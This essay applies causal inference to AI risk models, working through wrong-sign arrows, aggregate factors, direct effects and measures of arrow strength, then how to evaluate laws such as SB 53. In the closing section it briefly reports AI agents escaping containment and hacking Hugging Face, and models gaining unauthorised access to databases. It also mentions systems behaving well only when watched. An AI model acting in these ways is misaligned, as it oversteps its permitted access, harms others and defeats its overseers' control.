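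QURI's model contains a clear case of a wrong sign. The Longterm Wiki's *AI Governance* page describes governance as external mechanisms that affect misalignment risk, such as regulations, oversight bodies and liability frameworks. It then lists governance as increasing AI takeover (strong effect), long-term lock-in (medium) and human-caused catastrophe (weak). Taken literally, this means that more regulation and oversight would make AI systems much more likely to seize control.

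The AI Governance and Lab Safety Practices pages probably inherited their effects from their parent entry, Misalignment Potential. The wiki's entry for Misalignment Potential lists the same three effects with the same strengths, as does EA Crux Project's *Lab Safety Practices*, a page in an older copy of the wiki. Longterm Wiki's *Parameter Table* places both AI Governance and Lab Safety Practices under Misalignment Potential. Someone could defend the claim about governance, perhaps by arguing that strict rules would drive development into secret projects, but it is hard to believe that anyone considered safety teams and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) and concluded that they strongly increase takeover too.

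The entries make sense for the parent, since greater misalignment potential should make takeover more likely. A child should have the same sign as its parent only if it increases the parent. If governance lowers misalignment potential, and misalignment potential raises the risk of takeover, then governance lowers the risk by that route. Listing governance under Misalignment Potential shows only that the two are related, not whether governance raises or lowers it.

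The vague label made the error easier to miss. It isn't obvious what an increase in governance would be, so "AI governance increases AI takeover" can be read as "AI governance matters to AI takeover". Most editors would have questioned "Stricter testing rules increase AI takeover". Reversing the sign would not fully correct the entry, because "strong" was a rating of misalignment potential, and governance may change that potential only slightly.

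### Why an aggregate has no single effect

Even with the right sign, we would still have to define what it means to increase "AI governance". *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations* (Spirtes and Scheines, 2004) illustrates the difficulty with an invented example. Researchers find that total cholesterol causes heart disease, but don't know that the total combines LDL, which causes the disease, and HDL, which prevents it.

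| HDL | LDL | Total | Risk of heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 0.4 |
| High | Low | Medium | 0.1 |
| Low | High | Medium | 0.8 |
| High | High | High | 0.3 |

A doctor who sets a patient's total to medium may produce a risk of 0.1 or of 0.8, depending on which drug gets it there. Spirtes and Scheines call such a manipulation ambiguous. Observing patients gives yet another figure. In the example 20 percent of people have high HDL and 40 percent have high LDL, independently, so 12 percent of the population reach a medium total with the good mix and 32 percent with the bad one. The risk among people whose total happens to be medium is

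(0.12 × 0.1 + 0.32 × 0.8) / 0.44 ≈ 0.61

and neither drug would produce it. A randomised trial doesn't solve the problem. It would correctly report the effect of the drug it used, but nothing in its results would warn that another drug with the same effect on the total could do the opposite. Without knowing the drug, the most informative answer is the whole range, from 0.1 to 0.8.

An aggregate can still have a definite effect on some outcomes. In a second version of the example, heart disease depends only on total cholesterol, so it no longer matters how the doctor changes that total. The effect on another disease, which HDL alone causes, remains ambiguous. VanderWeele (2018) calls a hypothetical intervention well defined, for a given outcome and population, if setting the factor to a value leaves each individual with only one possible value of the outcome (or one probability distribution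 over values), given the state of the universe and the laws of nature. *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice* reports that a number of statisticians and philosophers won't use a variable as a cause unless interventions on it are well defined for the outcome in question.

Researchers disagree about how strictly to apply this, and obesity is again the test case. *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology* quotes the epidemiologists Hernán and Taubman, who hold that the outcome a person would have "when assigned to a BMI of 20 is too vague a concept". It objects that epidemiologists would then have to stop treating states such as obesity and high blood pressure as causes, and could study only interventions. Pearl's reply to Hernán and Taubman, *Does Obesity Shorten Life?*, treats manipulation as a convenient way to investigate causes, which exist whether or not anyone can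 manipulate them. Pearl has a point about science, since obesity may well shorten lives even if nobody can name a good way to reduce it. But a minister has to choose a particular way to reduce it, so for policy Hernán and Taubman are right to ask which one.

Suppose an index of AI governance gives a country one point each for a testing law, a reporting rule and a liability rule. Suppose also that these lower the number of incidents per 10,000 deployments by 6, 2 and 2. One more point on the index then prevents either six incidents or two. Tsao and colleagues give the general formula for components whose effects simply add up:

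effect of one more point = Σ_j β_j d_j

Here β_j is the effect of one unit of component j, and d_j is how much that component changes when the index rises by one point. Anyone who states "the effect of governance" has assumed values for d_j, usually without saying so.

Comparing countries can even make governance look harmful. A country with only the testing law scores one point and prevents six incidents, while a country with the other two rules scores two points and prevents four. Going from one point to two therefore seems to cause two more incidents, although every rule in the index prevents some. Caetano, Caetano and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Inference for Aggregated Treatment*, call a comparison like this incongruent, because the total rises while at least one component falls. They looked for such comparisons in data on children's enrichment activities, which combine activities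 such as homework, music lessons and sports. In some of the estimates of the effect of an extra unit of activity, incongruent comparisons made up at least 30 to 40 percent of the weight. Estimates that excluded these comparisons were about twice as large.

Analysts sometimes get around confounding by using an instrument, an outside event that shifts the treatment and affects the outcome in no other way. A treaty deadline that pushes countries to legislate might be one. But Tsao and colleagues show that the resulting estimate weights each component by how far the instrument moved it. If the deadline mainly produced reporting rules, the estimate would be close to two incidents per point, which would badly understate the effect a testing law could have.

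*A Unified Theory of Scale* (2026) proves that an average has a definite effect in a linear model in only two cases: when all the parts have the same effect, or when the only permitted change is to shift every part by the same amount. AI policy is unlikely to meet either condition, because a testing law and a reporting rule do different things and legislatures tend to pass them separately.

"Misalignment potential" is harder still, because the Longterm Wiki groups technical safety, lab practices and governance under it. A moderate level might mean good technical methods and no law, or poor methods and a strict law. These combinations could be equally safe within one country, but a developer abroad might use the good methods and wouldn't be subject to the law.

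Even the direction of an arrow between two aggregates can be uncertain. Suppose "governance" averages testing laws and emergency recalls, and "misalignment" averages faults in new systems and incidents in old ones. Testing laws reduce faults, and incidents lead to recalls. Leaving other links aside, a change in testing laws affects misalignment through faults, so the arrow runs from governance to misalignment. But if the number of incidents changes instead, recalls change in response and the arrow runs the other way. *Phenomenological Causality* (2022) gives a toy model with this structure and concludes that the causal direction depends on which actions are available.

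### Double counting

If a diagram has arrows to the same target from both a whole and its parts, readers who add the effects will count some of them twice. Suppose a diagram has an arrow to the incident rate from each of the three rules, and another from the governance index, labeled with the average effect of one index point, about 3.3 incidents prevented. Passing the testing law would then seem to prevent six incidents through its own arrow and 3.3 more through the index, although it really prevents only six. In Berrie and colleagues' notation, the arrow from the index would be dashed, so readers would know not to add its effect to the others.

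Overlapping categories can also lead to double counting, even if neither contains the other. The wiki's table rates "AI Governance", under Misalignment Potential, at 60 out of 100 for its impact on existential risk, and "Governance", under Civilizational Competence, at 55. A good testing law would probably improve both, so adding up the benefits would count some of them twice. "Racing Intensity" and "Coordination" also have separate entries under different parents, though developers coordinate partly by not racing.

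Holding the whole fixed creates a different problem. Berrie and colleagues give the example of carbohydrates and diabetes. With total energy intake held fixed, eating more carbohydrate means eating less protein or fat, so the analysis estimates the effect of that substitution. Similarly, an analyst who adjusts for a developer's total safety budget estimates the effect of moving money into testing from other safety work. That may be worth knowing, but a law that forces developers to spend more overall would have a different effect.

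### What "direct" depends on

Whether a factor is direct depends on how much detail the diagram shows. In the small example, repairs (F) become an indirect factor if we add a node between F and misaligned behaviour (M) for the number of faults that users run into. If we instead remove testing and repairs, the law gets its own arrow to M and becomes a direct factor. The law's total effect, summed over every path, is the same in all three diagrams. A factor's place in QURI's layer of direct factors is therefore not evidence that it has a large effect.

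Pearl (2001), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, makes the idea precise by specifying what happens to the factors in between. For the controlled direct effect, one sets the mediator Z to the same chosen value z for everyone, and then changes X from a reference value x* to x:

CDE_z = E(Y_{x,z}) − E(Y_{x*,z})

For the natural direct effect, each individual keeps whatever value of the mediator he or she would have had under x*:

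NDE = E(Y_{x,Z_{x*}}) − E(Y_{x*})

Y_{x,z} is the value Y would take if X were set to x and Z to z, and E is the average over the population. Pearl's example is a patient who takes aspirin only when treated with a certain drug, and for whom the drug works only with aspirin. The natural direct effect of the drug on this patient is zero, because the patient would take no aspirin without treatment. The controlled direct effect is not zero if the doctor prescribes aspirin whether or not the patient gets the drug.

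In the small example, competitive pressure (C) affects misaligned behaviour both directly and through repairs. Suppose that no hidden factor affects both repairs and behaviour, and that the numbers of misaligned actions per 1,000 tasks are as follows.

| Competition | If a developer fixes most faults | If a developer fixes few faults | Share of developers that fix most faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 2 | 4 | 80% |
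| Fierce | 3 | 10 | 40% |

The average is 2.4 under mild competition and 7.2 under fierce competition, so the total effect is 4.8. The controlled direct effect is 1 if every developer has to fix most faults, and 6 if every developer fixes few. The natural direct effect is the change when competition becomes fierce but each developer still makes the repairs it would have made under mild competition, which is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 6 = 2.0.

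According to *Average Controlled and Average Natural Micro Direct Effects in Summary Causal Graphs* (2024), the total effect minus the controlled direct effect generally can't be read as an indirect effect. Here, subtracting the controlled effect of 6 from the total gives −1.2, which would mean that competition improved behaviour by discouraging repairs. Subtracting the natural direct effect instead leaves 2.8, the harm from fewer repairs once competition is fierce. Pearl's natural indirect effect, which keeps competition mild but gives developers the repairs they would make under fierce competition, is only 0.8. These last two figures would be equal in a linear system, but they differ here because an unfixed fault does more damage at a firm in a hurry.

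Which direct effect matters depends on the policy. If a regulator requires every developer to fix most faults, the remaining effect of competition is the controlled direct effect, which is 1. If a policy only stops competition from affecting repairs, without setting a standard, the remaining effect is the natural direct effect, which is 2.0. The natural effect is harder to estimate because it requires knowing what a developer under fierce competition would have repaired under mild competition, and nobody can observe the same developer in both conditions at once.

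### Rewriting a vague factor

Most of these problems are easier to spot when a factor is a quantity with a unit, a direction and a date. The Open University's *Causal loop diagrams* advises choosing names that fit after "level of", "amount of" or "size of", and preferring neutral or positive terms. This is a useful check but a weak one, since "level of AI governance" passes it. The small example might use names like these:

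| Vague factor | Rewritten factor |
|---|---|
| AI governance | Percentage of newly released AI systems that the law required developers to test, in 2027 |
| Competitive pressure | Number of rival systems released in the six months before the vote on the law |
| Testing effort | Person-hours of testing per system before release, in 2028 |
| Misalignment potential | Actions contrary to the user's instructions per million tasks, in 2029 |

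A factor's name should make clear what a higher value means. Anyone who files one factor under another should also write down whether the child raises or lowers the parent before copying any of the parent's effects to the child.

Dates show whether a cause comes before its supposed effect, and they matter even more for aggregates. Berrie and colleagues discuss metabolic syndrome, a diagnosis that combines waist size, blood pressure, blood fats and blood sugar. Sleep apnoea may result from a large waist and in turn raise blood sugar, so it can be a consequence of one component and a cause of another. An analyst must then either adjust for it and block part of the syndrome's effect, or leave confounding in place. An index that combined a 2024 reporting rule with a 2027 testing law would have the same problem if the rule exposed a scandal in 2025 that led to the law.

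The next check is to list the ways the factor could reach a given value. If they would affect the target differently, the factor needs splitting, and only the parts should then have arrows to the target. For example, the percentage of systems that the law covers could rise because legislators include small developers or because they include open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, and the two extensions may not prevent the same number of incidents.

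Berrie and colleagues point out that splitting a factor into more components makes it harder to find cases with every relevant combination of values. With only a few dozen countries to compare, this soon becomes a problem, so it makes sense to stop splitting once the remaining versions of a factor would have roughly the same effect on the target. A precise unit can also leave out part of what people were worried about. For example, counting actions contrary to instructions will miss a system that behaves well only while someone is watching. Covering that case requires a second factor with its own unit, such as the difference between a system's error rates when it is and isn't observed.

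## What the strength of an arrow measures

The Longterm Wiki's drawing rules define three labels for its arrows. Strong means "Direct, well-established causal link", medium means a meaningful but indirect influence, and weak means a minor or speculative one. These definitions combine the size of an effect, its directness, and how sure people are that it exists. A testing law might have a direct, well-documented effect on testing effort that amounts to only two extra hours per system. Competitive pressure might double the rate of misaligned behaviour even though nobody has shown that it does. The law's arrow would then be labelled strong and the arrow from competition weak, which would mislead readers looking for large effects.

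The wiki has a separate field for confidence, so an author who suspects a large effect but isn't sure of it may lower both the confidence and the strength, counting the same doubt twice. Whether an effect is direct doesn't show how large it is. Under the rules, authors shouldn't give every arrow the same strength. Varying the strengths makes a diagram easier to read, but authors have to invent differences when the effects are about equal. Arrows are medium by default, so readers can't tell whether an author chose that strength or never considered it.

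A diagram doesn't strictly need arrow strengths. Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues (2013) point out in *Quantifying causal influences* that the arrows and the probabilities behind them already contain everything needed to predict an intervention. They want a measure of strength because anyone drawing a diagram has to decide which weak arrows to leave out. They add that the right measure may depend heavily on its purpose.

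### One arrow, several strengths

Suppose a coin toss decides whether each developer runs its tests before a release. Of the developers that skip the tests, 40 in 100 have a serious incident within a year, compared with 10 in 100 of those that run them. These numbers are invented, but they show how much the proposed measures of strength disagree.

The simplest measure is the difference that an intervention makes to the probability of the outcome. With X for skipping tests and Y for an incident, it is

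P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) − P(Y = 1 | do(X = 0)) = 0.40 − 0.10 = 0.30

Statisticians call this the average causal effect. If every developer skipped its tests instead of running them, there would be 30 more incidents per 100 developers. *Foundations of a Probabilistic Theory of Causal Strength* (Sprenger, 2017) compares seven measures and defends this one as the default, partly because multiplying the effects of the links in a chain gives the effect of the whole chain. If a law raises the share of developers that test by 50 percentage points, and affects incidents in no other way, it prevents 0.5 × 30 = 15 incidents per 100 developers. An analyst can also estimate the effects on mutually exclusive outcomes, such as minor and serious incidents, separately and then add them.

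Dividing the two probabilities gives a ratio of 4, which is called the relative risk in medicine. Sprenger objects that adding an irrelevant outcome to the effect doesn't change the ratio. By this measure, a painkiller has as large an effect on "relieving a headache and lowering cholesterol" as on relieving a headache, even if it does nothing to cholesterol. A doctor who relied on the ratio might prescribe the painkiller for both.

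Cheng (1997), in *From Covariation to Causation*, proposes a measure called causal power, the probability that a cause produces the effect when the cause is present. This can differ from the observed probability of the effect, because other causes may be at work too. A developer that skips its tests avoids an incident only if neither the skipped tests nor anything else produces one. If these causes act independently, then

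1 − 0.40 = (1 − 0.10)(1 − p)

so the power p is one third. In general, for a cause i and an effect e,

power to produce = [P(e | i) − P(e | not i)] / [1 − P(e | not i)]

power to prevent = [P(e | not i) − P(e | i)] / P(e | not i)

Both formulas require that the other causes of e be equally common whether or not i is present. Glymour (2013) shows in *Psychological and Normative Theories of Causal Power and the Probabilities of Causes* that the upper formula amounts to a noisy-OR model, in which each of several causes can produce the effect but sometimes fails to. The lower formula corresponds to a noisy-AND model, in which the effect occurs only if something produces it and nothing stops it.

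Causal power depends on how one names the factor. For the same developers and the same arrow, skipping tests has a power of 0.33 to produce incidents, while running tests has a power of (0.40 − 0.10) / 0.40 = 0.75 to prevent them. The difference in probability changes sign, but its size stays at 0.30.

Sometimes it is impossible to infer causal power from the data. Cheng recalls an allergy test in which a doctor put samples of food on scratches in the skin. Hives appeared at every spot, but this patient got hives from scratches alone, so the test couldn't show whether any of the foods caused them. Similarly, a preventive effect can't be measured if the outcome wouldn't have occurred anyway, as in a trial of a headache drug on people who never had headaches. A law against AI catastrophes has this second problem. If no country has had a catastrophe, countries with and without the law have the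 same record, however effective the law would be.

Lawyers and accident investigators usually want to know about a particular case. The probability of necessity applies to a developer that skipped its tests and had an incident, and is the chance that it would have had none if it had tested. The probability of sufficiency applies to a developer that tested and had no incident, and is the chance that skipping would have led to one:

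PN = P(Y would be 0 if X were 0 | X = 1, Y = 1)

PS = P(Y would be 1 if X were 1 | X = 0, Y = 0)

If testing never causes an incident, out of every 100 developers, 10 would have an incident either way, 30 would have one only if they skipped their tests, and 60 would have none. If all 100 skipped their tests, 40 would have an incident, and testing would have prevented 30 of those, so the probability of necessity (PN) is 0.75. If all 100 tested, 90 would have no incident, and skipping would have caused one at 30 of those, so the probability of sufficiency (PS) is 0.33.

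Both figures assume that testing never causes an incident, which the experiment can't confirm. If testing could occasionally cause one, for instance because a dangerous result leaked, the same data would fit any probability of necessity from 0.75 to 1. Sprenger uses the two terms more loosely, with sufficiency as the probability of an incident given skipping (0.40) and necessity as the probability of no incident given testing (0.90). Their sum minus one is again 0.30.

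A path coefficient is the number of standard deviations by which the effect changes when a cause rises by one standard deviation and the other direct causes stay fixed. If half of the developers skip their tests, the standard deviation is 0.5 for skipping and 0.43 for having an incident, so the coefficient is 0.30 × 0.5 / 0.43, or about 0.35.

Janzing and colleagues treat an arrow as a wire that carries information, and measure its strength by what happens when someone cuts it. After the cut, the effect responds to a value of the cause drawn at random from its usual distribution. For example, instead of giving a vaccine to the people who ask for it, one would hand out the same number of doses at random. The strength of the arrow is the distance between the original distribution and the one after the cut:

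strength of X → Y = Σ P(x, y, z) log [ P(y | x, z) / Σ_x′ P(y | x′, z) P(x′) ]

Here z is the other direct causes of Y, and x′ is the random replacement for x. The developer example has no z, and the arrow's strength is 0.09 bits, using base-2 logarithms. The measure covers effects of any shape, including changes in spread that leave the average unchanged, but it has no sign, so a law that increased misaligned behaviour could score the same as one that reduced it.

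| Measure | Question it answers | Half of developers skip tests | One in ten skips tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability difference | How much more likely is an incident if developers skip tests? | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Probability ratio | How many times as likely is it? | 4 | 4 |
| Causal power | How often does skipping produce an incident where nothing else would? | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Probability of necessity | Would testing have prevented this incident? | 0.75 | 0.75 |
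| Probability of sufficiency | Would skipping have caused an incident here? | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Path coefficient | How many standard deviations does the outcome move? | 0.35 | 0.27 |
| Information strength | How much does the observed pattern depend on this link? | 0.09 bits | 0.04 bits |

The last two measures fall when skipping becomes rare, even though skipping is just as dangerous for a developer that does it. This makes them poor guides to new policies. If no country has a testing law, the law doesn't vary, so its arrow carries zero bits. Janzing and colleagues discuss an alternative called channel capacity, the strongest dependence a link could carry if the cause varied in the most informative way. They prefer to measure actual influence, partly because effects of rare values are hard to estimate from sparse data. That is a fair reason when describing a system as it is, but legislatures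 usually ask about laws that are rare or have never existed.

### The small example in numbers

Path coefficients are practical because they can be combined across a whole diagram. Sewall Wright used them to find out how far heredity and environment explained the coat colours of guinea pigs. Dong (2024) reports in *Wright's path analysis* that, in a population that mated at random, heredity accounted for 42.2 percent of the variation, irregularities in development for 57.5 percent, and the environment for very little. Wright could take some of his coefficients from Mendel's laws of inheritance. AI policy has no comparable source of coefficients, so the ones below are invented.

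| Arrow | Path coefficient |
|---|---|
| Law → testing (L → T) | 0.5 |
| Testing → repairs (T → F) | 0.6 |
| Repairs → misaligned behaviour (F → M) | −0.4 |
| Competition → law (C → L) | −0.3 |
| Competition → testing (C → T) | −0.4 |
| Competition → misaligned behaviour (C → M) | 0.3 |

Wright's path rule gives the correlation between any two factors by multiplying the coefficients along each path that connects them and adding the products. In the version taught at UC Irvine (2021), a path counts only if no two arrowheads meet along it. Three paths between the law and misaligned behaviour qualify.

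| Path | Product | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| L → T → F → M | 0.5 × 0.6 × (−0.4) | −0.120 |
| L ← C → M | (−0.3) × 0.3 | −0.090 |
| L ← C → T → F → M | (−0.3) × (−0.4) × 0.6 × (−0.4) | −0.029 |
| Correlation between L and M | | −0.239 |

Only the path L → T → F → M runs forwards from the law, so the law's total effect is −0.12. The correlation is about −0.24, so half of it comes from competition. The path L → T ← C → M doesn't contribute to the correlation, because two arrowheads meet at T. Including it would add −0.06 and make the law look more closely tied to good behaviour than it is.

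If half of the countries have the law, its standard deviation is 0.5, so passing it is a change of two standard deviations and reduces misaligned behaviour by 0.24 standard deviations. A simple comparison of countries with and without the law would show a gap of 0.48 standard deviations, twice the real effect. If only one country in ten had the law, passing it would reduce misaligned behaviour by the same amount, but the law's total effect in standardised units would shrink from −0.12 to about −0.07, assuming that misaligned behaviour varied as much as before.

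An analyst who measured competition and included it in a linear regression would recover the law's effect of −0.12, but not if L and M also had an unmeasured common cause. *Towards Conditional Path Analysis* (2020), which attributes the underlying rule to Wright and Pearl, describes how to draw such a cause as a two-headed arrow labeled with the covariance it creates between the unexplained parts of the two factors. If public anxiety about AI is such a cause and adds a covariance of −0.05 between L and M, their correlation becomes −0.29, while the law's effect is still −0.12.

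The total effect of competition is the sum of three forward paths:

0.3 + (−0.4) × 0.6 × (−0.4) + (−0.3) × 0.5 × 0.6 × (−0.4) = 0.300 + 0.096 + 0.036 = 0.432

Most of competition's effect comes from the direct arrow C → M. If a regulator fixed every developer's testing effort at the same level, competition could no longer act through testing or through the law, but 0.30 of its total effect of 0.43 would remain. Per standard deviation, competition has 3.6 times the effect of the law. This doesn't make it the better target, because a government may find it much harder to change competition by one standard deviation than to change the law by one.

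*Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions* (2020) distinguishes the influence that originates with a factor from the influence it passes on from its causes. In a linear model, one can calculate the part that originates with a factor by squaring its total effect and multiplying by the share of its variance that its causes in the diagram don't explain. By this measure, competition accounts for 18.7 percent of the variance in misaligned behaviour, the law for 1.3 percent, testing for 2.7 percent and repairs for 10.2 percent. The remaining 67.1 percent comes from causes outside the diagram.

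The law explains barely one percent of the variance in misaligned behaviour between countries, but passing it would lower that behaviour by about a quarter of a standard deviation. An opponent could truthfully cite the first figure and a supporter the second. The minister wants to know what passing the law would change, which the second figure measures, while the share of variance describes why countries differ now.

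Even two arrows with equal coefficients can differ in information strength. If all the factors are normally distributed, an arrow with coefficient a carries

½ log₂(1 + a² / s²) bits

where s² is the share of the effect's variance that its drawn causes leave unexplained. The arrows C → T and F → M both have coefficients of size 0.4, but they carry 0.21 and 0.15 bits. More of the variation in M is unexplained, so the same push is harder to detect there.

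### When other causes change the strength

These calculations assume that effects are linear and add up, and that the diagram has no loops. They also assume that the strength of one arrow doesn't depend on any other factor, which is often false. In the earlier table of competition and repairs, fixing few faults instead of most added two misaligned actions per 1,000 tasks under mild competition and seven under fierce competition. An average of the two would be wrong for both situations, and it would change whenever the level of competition changed.

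Causal power can remove some of this dependence. In the noisy-OR model, skipping tests keeps its power of one third regardless of the other causes. If those causes produce an incident 10 percent of the time, skipping tests raises the probability to 40 percent, a difference of 30 points. If they produce one 70 percent of the time, it raises the probability to only 80 percent, a difference of 10 points, because most of the developers it would have harmed would have had an incident anyway. Since the power is the same in both cases, one could in principle measure it in one country and use it in another.

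This works only if the causes act independently. In Cheng's example of causes that don't, a lit cigarette and a dry forest together start a fire. *Assessing Interactive Causal Influence* (Novick and Cheng, 2004) extends the theory to such combinations by giving each one its own causal power. A rushed release and a missed fault might also interact, if the fault matters only in a system that nobody has time to supervise. The combination would then need its own strength, and no number on the separate arrows from C and F could replace it.

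A factor can affect the outcome in every case and still have an average effect of zero. Janzing and colleagues use the example of a switch Y that is on when exactly one of two inputs, X and Z, is on. If the inputs are independent fair coin tosses, Y is on half the time whether X is set to on or off. But once Z is fixed, X determines Y completely. A testing law could come close to this if it reduced incidents in countries with competent inspectors and increased them in other countries by giving false assurance. A researcher who averaged over both kinds of country might find no effect and recommend deleting the arrow.

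Backups can also hide an arrow's importance. In another of Janzing and colleagues' examples, a sender copies a message onto three wires and the receiver accepts the majority version. Cutting one wire changes nothing, so each arrow has a strength of zero, even though cutting all three destroys the message. Similarly, if three reviewers decided by majority whether a system was safe to release and always agreed, each reviewer's arrow would have a strength of zero, and deleting every zero-strength arrow would remove all three reviewers from the diagram.

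Sprenger accepts that strength is relative to circumstances and thinks claims about strength should specify them. Yellow fever vaccination makes a large difference to people who travel where the disease is common and almost none to people who stay away. Sprenger also discusses an assassin who poisons a king while a second assassin waits with a gun. The poison kills the king, but it barely changes his chance of dying. Similarly, in a country where large customers already refused to buy untested systems, a testing law might be the stated reason for every test and still change very little.

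If an outcome has three yes-or-no causes that can interact in any way, a full description needs eight probabilities, one for each combination. A noisy-OR model needs only four, one for each cause and one for everything else. With ten causes, the full description needs 1,024 and the noisy-OR model needs 11. Analysts therefore have a good practical reason to assume that the causes act independently, but that is a claim about the world and may be false.

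### Why labels cannot rank paths

Labels such as strong and weak can have a precise meaning. Renooij and van der Gaag (2013), in *Enhancing QPNs for Trade-off Resolution*, define them with a cut-off on how much a cause changes the probability of its effect. An influence is strong if the change is at least as large as the cut-off for every combination of the other causes, and weak if it is never larger than the cut-off. An arrow whose effect is above the cut-off in some circumstances and below it in others fits neither definition. This is awkward, but it makes the dependence on other causes explicit, which the wiki's labels do not.

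In Renooij and van der Gaag's example, antibiotics reduce diarrhoea by curing typhoid but also cause it by disturbing gut bacteria. With plus and minus signs alone, one can't tell whether antibiotics make diarrhoea more or less likely. Renooij and van der Gaag set the cut-off between weak and strong arrows at 0.30. Both arrows on the typhoid route are then strong and both on the bacterial route are weak, so the effect through typhoid must be at least as large as the effect through gut bacteria, and antibiotics reduce diarrhoea overall. The choice of cut-off still matters, because the effect of antibiotics on typhoid is 0.34 and a cut-off of 0.35 would have made that arrow weak.

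The method works here because the routes have equal length and one is strong throughout. Renooij and van der Gaag show that a chain of two strong influences may be larger or smaller than a single weak one, because the product of numbers below one is smaller than each of them. In the small example, with a cut-off of 0.35 on the size of the path coefficients, all three arrows in C → T → F → M are strong and the shortcut C → M is weak. But the strong route contributes 0.096 and the weak shortcut contributes 0.30. A policymaker who followed the strongest arrows would therefore concentrate on the route with the smaller effect.

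Adding a third label doesn't help. Suppose a testing law works through a strong arrow followed by a weak one, and a liability rule works through two medium arrows. Comparing the two policies still requires assigning numbers to the labels.

| Strong, medium, weak | Testing law (strong × weak) | Liability rule (medium × medium) | Larger effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.5, 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.25 | Liability rule |
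| 0.9, 0.5, 0.3 | 0.27 | 0.25 | Testing law |

Both sets of numbers follow the order of the labels, and neither is an unreasonable reading of them. The testing law has the larger estimated effect whenever strong times weak exceeds medium squared, and the labels don't determine whether it does. More careful labelling wouldn't solve this, because the experts could agree on every label and still disagree about which policy has the larger effect.

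Some paths can be compared reliably. If every strength lies between zero and one, path A has at least as large an effect as path B when A has no more arrows than B and each arrow in A can be matched with a different arrow in B that is no stronger. For example, a strong arrow followed by a medium one always has a larger effect than a medium arrow followed by a weak one. Most real choices between policies are less clear-cut, and a policy may affect the outcome through several paths, some helpful and some harmful.

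A more useful entry for the arrow L → T would read "passing the law adds 20 to 60 person-hours of testing per system within two years, at the present level of competition", with the evidence recorded in the confidence field. Even if the range is only an expert's guess, another expert can dispute it more easily than the word "medium". Errors in such guesses still compound along a path.

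## The links from a law to developers' practice to model behaviour

A single arrow from a testing law to misaligned behaviour combines at least four links. Developers have to comply with the law, compliance has to change how they work, the new practice has to alter a technical property of their models, and that change has to affect how the models behave once people use them. Any of these links can fail while the others hold.

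| Link | Place in the small example | What one could count | What would test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule to compliance | First half of L → T | Share of covered developers that file what the law requires | Compare developers just above and just below the size at which the law applies |
| Compliance to practice | Second half of L → T | Hours of testing, postponed releases, repairs before release | Compare changes at developers the law covers with changes at developers it doesn't |
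| Practice to model | T → F | Failures on tests the developer has never seen | Train copies of one model in different ways |
| Model to harm | F → M | Incidents per million tasks | Give the repaired version to randomly chosen users |

Suppose 90 percent of developers comply with a testing law, and 40 percent of those test more than they otherwise would have. Suppose the extra testing removes a fifth of the faults in their systems, and half of all incidents come from faults of that kind. If the developers are otherwise alike, the law prevents 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 3.6 percent of incidents, so high compliance can accompany a small reduction in incidents. If each figure other than the compliance rate could be as low as half or as high as double its assumed value, the law prevents between 0.45 and 29 percent of incidents.

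### Disclosure and risk-assessment duties

California passed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in 2025. "Frontier" refers to the most capable general-purpose models. As *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the law, companies design their own risk management practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and public bodies check the companies' claims. New York, with its RAISE Act, and Illinois have followed. According to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), all three states have enacted rules on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Developers who sign the Code of Practice under the EU AI Act are asked to estimate and model systemic risks, meaning risks to society at large.

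Researchers know a good deal about what such rules contain. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026) classifies over 1,000 governance documents by the risks, actors and industries they cover. This classification can show which risks legislators have overlooked, but it covers only the text of the rules, and all four links come after that.

Compliance is hard to measure when nobody has defined it. SB 53 and the EU AI Act both call for assessments of systemic risk but largely leave the methods open, according to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026). The Code of Practice calls for "state of the art" methods without specifying them. The European Commission has defined the phrase elsewhere, in a request to standards bodies quoted in *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and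 colleagues, 2024), but the definition refers to what practitioners accept as good practice. Jackson and colleagues find no consensus on what that is for AI risk modelling. One developer could file a detailed quantitative model and another a few pages of prose, and an inspector would have trouble showing that either had broken the rule.

Nuclear regulators had an easier job because engineers could break a reactor accident down into smaller failures, estimate a probability for each and combine them, as the US Reactor Safety Study did in 1975. This method works if people can list the ways a system might fail. Jackson and colleagues argue that nobody can yet do this for general-purpose AI, so a precise legal standard might entrench a bad method.

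Earlier voluntary commitments had the same weakness. Sixteen AI developers signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024, and companies have since published safety frameworks. Counting the frameworks gives a respectable compliance rate, but the count includes two that the commitments can't have caused, because Anthropic and OpenAI published theirs in 2023, before the summit. A framework is also only a plan, and it may describe what the developer was already doing.

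A developer can also comply fully with a law that doesn't cover the relevant event. In 2026, AI agents from OpenAI broke out of their containment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state said the hack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, thinks the governor should have signed his earlier, broader bill, SB 1047, instead of vetoing it. One case can't show how often the threshold excludes serious events. To find out, someone outside the reporting system would have to collect incidents and work out what share the law covers.

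It is harder to establish whether SB 53 has changed what developers do. Singer and colleagues write that in the year after it passed, models exploited previously unknown software vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to external databases, risks that had been hypothetical before. The models also became much more capable during that year, which is a far more likely explanation than the law, although a simple before-and-after comparison would suggest that the law made AI more dangerous.

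Reporting duties distort the comparison further, because they change the share of incidents that developers report. Suppose a country has 100 incidents a year and developers report 20 of them. A new law reduces the number of incidents to 60 and leads developers to report 36 of them. The official count rises by 80 percent even though the actual number of incidents falls by 40 percent.

Comparing states doesn't solve the problem. The same few developers sell the most capable models in California and in states without such a law, and they are unlikely to train a separate version for each. If SB 53 made a developer test more, users in the other states would benefit too, so there would be no difference between the states even though the law had worked. New York's law would be even harder to evaluate, because developers that already follow California's rules may have little left to change.

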